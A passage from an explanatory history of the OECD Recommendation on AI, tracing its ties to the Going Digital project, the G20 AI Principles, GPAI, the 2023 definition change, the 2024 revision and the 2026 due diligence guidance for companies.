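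"Artificial Intelligence in Society" was also revised after CDEP had declassified it. Chapter 5 mentions the 42 governments that adhered to the Recommendation on 22 May, six weeks after the committee cleared the text. Such revisions may explain why two accounts of the sequence differ. The official history of the Recommendation credits the OECD's analytical work with having "demonstrated the need" for a stable international policy environment, which puts the research first, while the report's foreword puts the Recommendation before the report. Both can be right if the research came first and the report was later updated to fit the adopted text.

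The AI report uses some material from Going Digital. Chapter 4's bibliography includes the project's final report and four presentations from the 2017 conference. Three of those presentations support the discussion of safety and liability, including the argument that a mere passenger in a driverless car cannot be at fault for a crash. Chapter 3 takes its pictures of satellite monitoring in agriculture from two other presentations from the conference. The project deserves some credit for these presentations, although the conference was planned before the project began.

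### AI in the project's final report

The final report organises digital policy into seven dimensions: access, use, innovation, jobs, social prosperity, trust and market openness. AI is not one of them, and it does not appear in any heading in the table of contents.

It discusses AI mainly in three paragraphs of the chapter on technology, alongside cloud computing, blockchain and other parts of a digital "ecosystem". The OECD defines AI there as the ability of machines and systems "to acquire and apply knowledge", for instance by recognising patterns or making decisions. This differs from the definition of the expert group, which approved its model only in February. The passage mentions medical diagnosis, Netflix recommendations and the possibility that robots will displace workers. It does not discuss biased algorithms or the difficulty of explaining their decisions, although the 2018 interim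 report had raised both with ministers.

On innovation, the AI report and the final report's executive summary both put AI start-ups' share of private equity investment at 12% in the first half of 2018. The AI report explains how the OECD arrived at this estimate, so it is the content most likely to have come to the project from the AI work. Both reports also describe autonomous systems as ones that "make and execute decisions with no or little human input". That phrase may come from an older OECD text, since the AI report cites the *Digital Economy Outlook 2017* in the same paragraph.

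The Going Digital final report's summary of its trust dimension is about digital security, privacy and online consumers. One would most expect the two reports to overlap here, because trust in AI was the expert group's whole subject. Both reports recommend managing risk instead of trying to eliminate it, an approach the OECD had already applied to digital security. The future agenda in the final report's executive summary covers competition, privacy, data flows, inequality, trust in government, democracy and the future of the firm, but not AI, even though CDEP was two months away from approving a Recommendation on it.

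In its chapter on jobs, the project was already calling in January 2019 for "fair transitions" into new jobs, "including through social dialogue". Both expressions reappear in the Recommendation's advice to governments on work. They may have come from Going Digital, but they were also in common use among the OECD's employment specialists, and TUAC was pressing for similar language in both processes. The project's final report does show that "fair transition" was not coined for AI.

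### The same people on both reports

CDEP oversaw both reports, and its chair, Wonki Min, wrote the editorial for the project's final report. Andrew Wyckoff, Dirk Pilat and Anne Carblanc of the directorate for science, technology and innovation supervised the staff work on both. Lesher, Gierten and Attrey, who drafted the project's final report, credit Perset among their many contributors, along with Gallia Daor, Alistair Nolan, Elettra Ronchi and Christian Reimsbach-Kounatze, who all wrote parts of the AI report.

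Perset and colleagues list 20 people as core authors, drafters of particular parts or advisers within the OECD, and 13 of them also contributed to the Going Digital project's final report. None of that report's three main drafters is on the list. This suggests that two writing teams drew on the same specialists, who could easily have exchanged figures and paragraphs without either bibliography showing it.

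The two overlapped so much that the OECD could present the AI work under either label. Its magazine printed an article on AI under the heading "Going Digital" (OECD Observer's *AI society* (2019)). However, Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, later told Japan SPOTLIGHT that both the Recommendation and the AI report came from work that began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". His account fits the sequence of events better than the Going Digital label does.

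### TUAC's verdict on the first phase

The trade unions had a seat on Going Digital's steering group but were not satisfied with the result. In TUAC's *Outcomes of the OECD's Going Digital first phase*, written around the time of the March summit, they praised the data, the overview of digital technologies and the discussion of jobs. Their main complaint was that the OECD had applied its usual policies without asking whether digitalisation called for different ones. They thought the final report was too optimistic about "business dynamism", promoted regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed rules) too strongly and too readily presented skills as the solution to every problem in the labour market. They also found its advice on national strategies top-down, with little room for parliaments or unions.

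Some of this criticism is fair. The executive summary recommends sandboxes and heavily emphasises training. It also calls for better social protection and fair transitions, but not for the full just transition framework that TUAC wanted, with funds to keep workers in their jobs or move them into good new ones. In his editorial, Min had already conceded one of the unions' points, that productivity gains no longer automatically raise wages for everyone. On policy disagreements, he wrote that each country would have to strike its own balance, which falls far short of the binding protections the unions wanted.

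TUAC said much less about AI than about platforms, competition and employment law. It noted that men in a few countries designed most AI, and it asked for unions to have a say in setting AI standards. Unions already had two seats in the expert group. CDEP turned the group's proposals into a draft Recommendation that same week.

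## The G20 AI Principles and what followed, June 2019 to 2026

Japan held the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries and the European Union, when the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. Less than three weeks later, on 8 and 9 June 2019 in Tsukuba, Japan chaired the first joint meeting of the G20's trade ministers and digital economy ministers. In their statement (G20, 2019), the ministers committed to a "human-centered approach to AI". They attached the G20 AI Principles as a guide, describing them as non-binding and "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI".

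The leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month, according to the OECD's official history of the Recommendation. Some other OECD publications use the slightly stronger word "endorsed."

### What the annex kept and what it left out

A footnote to the G20 (2019) annex acknowledges that it "draws from" the OECD text, which is an understatement. The five principles and five recommendations have the same numbers, the same headings and, apart from American spellings, the same wording as in the Recommendation of 2019. The annex even keeps the advice that governments should work together "in the OECD", although eight of the G20 countries were not members. The differences are in what surrounds the ten clauses:

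| Part of the text | OECD Recommendation of 2019 | G20 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Refers to earlier OECD standards | None |
| Definitions | AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI knowledge, AI actors, stakeholders | None |
| Principles 1.1 to 1.5 | Adherents should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| How to read the principles | As a whole | No instruction |
| Recommendations 2.1 to 2.5 | Adherents should implement them, with special attention to smaller firms | The G20 "takes note of" them |
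| Follow-up | CDEP monitors progress and reports to the Council within five years | None |

In diplomacy, to "take note" of a text is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. The G20 therefore supported the half of the text that is mostly about how developers and users of AI should behave, and only acknowledged the half about what governments should do. Neither the ministers' statement nor the OECD's later histories of the principles explain the difference.

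The missing definitions matter because four of the principles place duties on "AI actors". The Recommendation defines this term to include organisations that only deploy or operate AI, but the G20 annex does not define it.

### The six countries outside the Recommendation

By the time of the Tsukuba meeting, 13 of the 19 G20 countries had adhered to the Recommendation. The other six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) lists 46 adherents as of December 2023, and none of the six is among them.

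These six governments supported, through the annex, a principle that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Unlike governments that adhere to an OECD Recommendation, they were not expected to do their best to carry it out. The annex set no deadline and required no reports. In the accompanying statement, the G20 ministers promised only to "strive for" international cooperation and to share information, for instance through an online repository of digital policies.

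The G20 did some follow-up in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, when its digital economy task force collected examples of national AI policies. Seventeen G20 countries, the European Commission and several guest countries, including Singapore and Spain, replied to its survey, according to the OECD's background report, *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020). The seventeen included China, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The OECD took its Indian examples from its own database and had no information on South Africa.

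The survey asked each government for up to two policies that "aim at, or have the effect of" supporting the principles, so governments could list policies they had adopted for other reasons. China submitted eight governance principles that it had released in June 2019, the same month as the G20 text. Their headings include fairness, privacy and controllability, but not human rights or democratic values. Across all the replies, the OECD found many policies on research and development but few that focused mainly on safety or accountability.

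The background report also has an annex that explains what AI systems, lifecycles and actors are, which partly makes up for the definitions missing from the G20 text. However, OECD staff wrote the report, and it does not necessarily represent the views of G20 members.

### AI as a pillar of Going Digital

AI became one of the pillars of Going Digital in the project's second phase, which began in 2019. In July 2019, CDEP decided to set up the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020. The OECD launched its online AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, on the second day. The OECD (2020) overview of the meeting describes both the network and the observatory as part of the project's AI pillar. Just before the launch, the network held a joint session with the Going Digital steering group, whose chair, Yoichi Iida, also chaired CDEP.

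ONE AI was a larger successor to the expert group of 2018-19. It began with representatives of 30 countries, the European Commission, the four stakeholder groups and several international organisations. Its first tasks were to find a way to classify AI systems and to write practical guidance on the principles and the recommendations to governments.

The observatory brings together research on particular policy areas, statistics on AI, a database of national policies and guidance on the principles. The OECD developed the database with the European Commission, according to its leaflet *A platform to share and shape AI policies*. Companies and research institutes, including Microsoft, LinkedIn and Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, provided data or tools. By January 2024 the database covered 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions.

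Both products also have an origin outside the project. OECD staff were already planning the observatory in October 2018, and the Recommendation later instructed CDEP to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy. The OECD's official history presents the observatory and the network as responses to that instruction and does not mention Going Digital.

AI did not keep its prominent place in the project for long:

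| Phase | Main subjects | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| One, 2017-18 | Integrated policy framework, jobs, productivity, well-being, measurement | Part of one committee's own programme |
| Two, from 2019 | AI, blockchain | A pillar |
| Three, 2021-22 | Data governance | No pillar of its own |
| Four, to 2024 | Gaps in broadband access, governance of emerging technologies, the green transition | A case study within one pillar |

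Attrey writes in *Going Digital to Advance Data Governance for Growth and Well-being* that CDEP led the third phase of the Going Digital project with the committees on competition, health, statistics and trade. In the fourth phase, the OECD studied how governments can regulate new technologies, with AI as one example, according to its *Going Digital project* page.

The Going Digital project appears to have ended. In a note to the Council in April 2024, the OECD Secretary-General described it as having four phases "spanning 2017 to 2024" (OECD, 2024). The OECD still uses the name in publications such as a 2026 edition of the Integrated Policy Framework, which keeps the seven dimensions of the first phase (OECD, 2026). AI is still not one of them. It has its own cross-committee project, "Thriving with AI", which includes a recent OECD study of AI in government, according to CADE's *OECD publishes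 new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*.

### A working party and a global partnership

The AI work also outgrew the project by acquiring permanent institutions. In early 2022 CDEP turned ONE AI's group on national AI policies into an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance. According to the OECD's page on the working party, its members are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, and it directs the committee's AI programme. ONE AI, which had more than 400 experts by 2024, continues as an informal adviser. Under the OECD's terms of reference for the network, its groups cannot take official decisions or issue guidance for the organisation.

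An informal group that included company staff, academics and trade unionists proposed the principles in 2018-19, but the working party prepared the later review and revision for the committee (renamed the Digital Policy Committee in 2024). Outside groups can still take part in the working party, but governments control it.

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 to carry out research and pilot projects on responsible AI. The OECD hosted it, but GPAI was separate from the OECD's own AI work until July 2024, when the two organisations merged their AI work at a meeting in New Delhi under India's chairmanship. The integrated partnership had 44 member countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the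 number to 46.

The list of 46 GPAI members differs from the list of 46 governments that had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered but are not GPAI members. India and Saudi Arabia had not adhered by then, but they now belong to GPAI, whose stated purpose is to put the OECD AI Principles into practice. China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa remain outside GPAI.

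### The new definition of 2023

The first change to the Recommendation itself concerned the definition of an AI system. The committee and its working party approved a new definition on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD gives a reason for each change:

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humans define the objectives | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit" | To clarify what counts as an objective |
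| No mention of input | The system "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce outputs | To stress the role of input from people or machines |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" | To cover generative AI |
| "Real or virtual" environments | "Physical or virtual" environments | Clarity, and consistency with other international texts |
| Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems continue to change once in use |

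The old wording had become awkward for chatbots. They mostly produce text, which is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. They also learn much of their behaviour from examples, so developers do not write down every objective a chatbot pursues. The new definition covers both cases.

The OECD restored the word "infers" from the expert group's description. The word can be used to exclude ordinary software that only follows rules written by a programmer, although people can still disagree about where inference begins.

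### The report to the Council and the revision of 2024

The Council had asked in 2019 for a report within five years. The OECD delivered it in April 2024 and concluded that adherents were carrying out the Recommendation and that it remained "fit for purpose overall". Forty-one of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, up from only a few countries in 2017, and three more were writing one. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies drew on the principles.

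The number of strategies is weak evidence of the Recommendation's influence, because many governments would have written one anyway. The OECD compared the strategies with the principles and found much in common, but it did not test whether countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation behaved differently. It also relied largely on what governments reported about themselves. Its questionnaire on generative AI received 17 answers on the main opportunities and only seven on the main risks.

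The report is more informative about the difficulties adherents had. Some found the principles too general to turn into practical measures, and some lacked technical knowledge or money. Few had set up ways to evaluate their strategies. The unions had pressed for a fair transition for workers, but the OECD found that efforts to monitor AI's effects on jobs and to help workers through the change were "limited to date".

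Ministers adopted a broader revision on 3 May 2024. The EU had planned to adhere on the same occasion (Council of the European Union, 2024), and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 adherents after the revision, including the EU.

Several of the changes respond to generative AI. Under the revised principles, AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression, and should guard against misuse. Under a new safety clause, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways or risks causing undue harm. Traceability and risk management moved from the safety principle to the accountability principle, which now also mentions suppliers, labour rights and intellectual property. The first principle now includes environmental sustainability.

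The 2024 revision of the transparency principle broadened the information AI actors should provide and who should receive it, but weakened the commitment to provide it. The 2019 text called on AI actors to give people harmed by an outcome plain information on the factors and logic behind it, so that they could challenge it. The 2024 text extends this information to everyone a system affects and adds the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an outcome should still receive information that enables them to do so, but the text no longer specifies what that information should contain or that it should be plain.

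The unions gained a little, but not the firm rule of human command or the funded transition that TUAC had sought in 2018. "Capacity for human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination" as the example of a safeguard, and governments' support for displaced workers now includes social protection.

The revision did not change the G20 annex, a separate text that keeps its 2019 wording. G20 countries that have not adhered to the Recommendation have therefore not supported its new clauses on disinformation or on shutting down dangerous systems.

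### Guidance for companies in 2026

In the 2024 report, adherents had asked for more practical help. The OECD's main response for companies is its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026). Due diligence here means a company looks for harm that its own activities or its business partners may cause, tries to prevent it and reports on what it has done.

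The OECD published the guidance on 19 February (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). It released the guidance at an AI summit in India and planned an online tool for comparing national frameworks with it, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

The guidance covers companies that invest in, develop or use AI. It links the AI Principles to the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, which could give the principles some extra force. Governments that adhere to the guidelines run national contact points, such as Australia's AusNCP, that hear complaints about companies but cannot impose penalties.

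OECD staff present the guidance as "internationally agreed" and "government-backed". OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had campaigned for stronger wording for two years. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the network said it was disappointed that the text fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but it still considered the guidance a useful resource.

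The OECD also collects voluntary reports from developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 during another Japanese presidency. In late 2026 the OECD began publishing its analysis of reports under a second version of this framework, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. Another article, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organisations control AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The observatory now has an index that assesses how far countries have implemented the Recommendation, which may eventually provide better evidence than the self-reporting of 2024.

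### Non-binding principles and binding laws

In their answers for the 2024 report, several governments that had adhered to the Recommendation told the OECD that the principles alone might not address AI's risks and that regulation was also necessary. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective, particularly for the most advanced systems. The principles are not legally binding on companies or governments, and the most a government risks by ignoring them is an unfavourable report.

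Several laws and policies use the OECD's work. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both adopted the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its voluntary risk management framework, and the UK and Israel wrote non-binding national principles that reflect the OECD's.

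The definition is the clearest case of influence on binding law, and it matters because it helps determine which products a law covers. It does not show that the OECD's principles themselves became law. The AI Act, for example, requires companies that supply certain recruitment systems to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties resemble the OECD principles, but the EU also had its own source for them. An EU expert group had published ethics guidelines with similar requirements in April 2019, a month before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation.

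The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines are a better precedent for supporters of soft law. The OECD Secretary-General credits them as a basis for privacy legislation across OECD member countries. That influence built up over decades, and the AI Principles are only seven years old. The next report to the Council on how countries apply them is due by May 2029.
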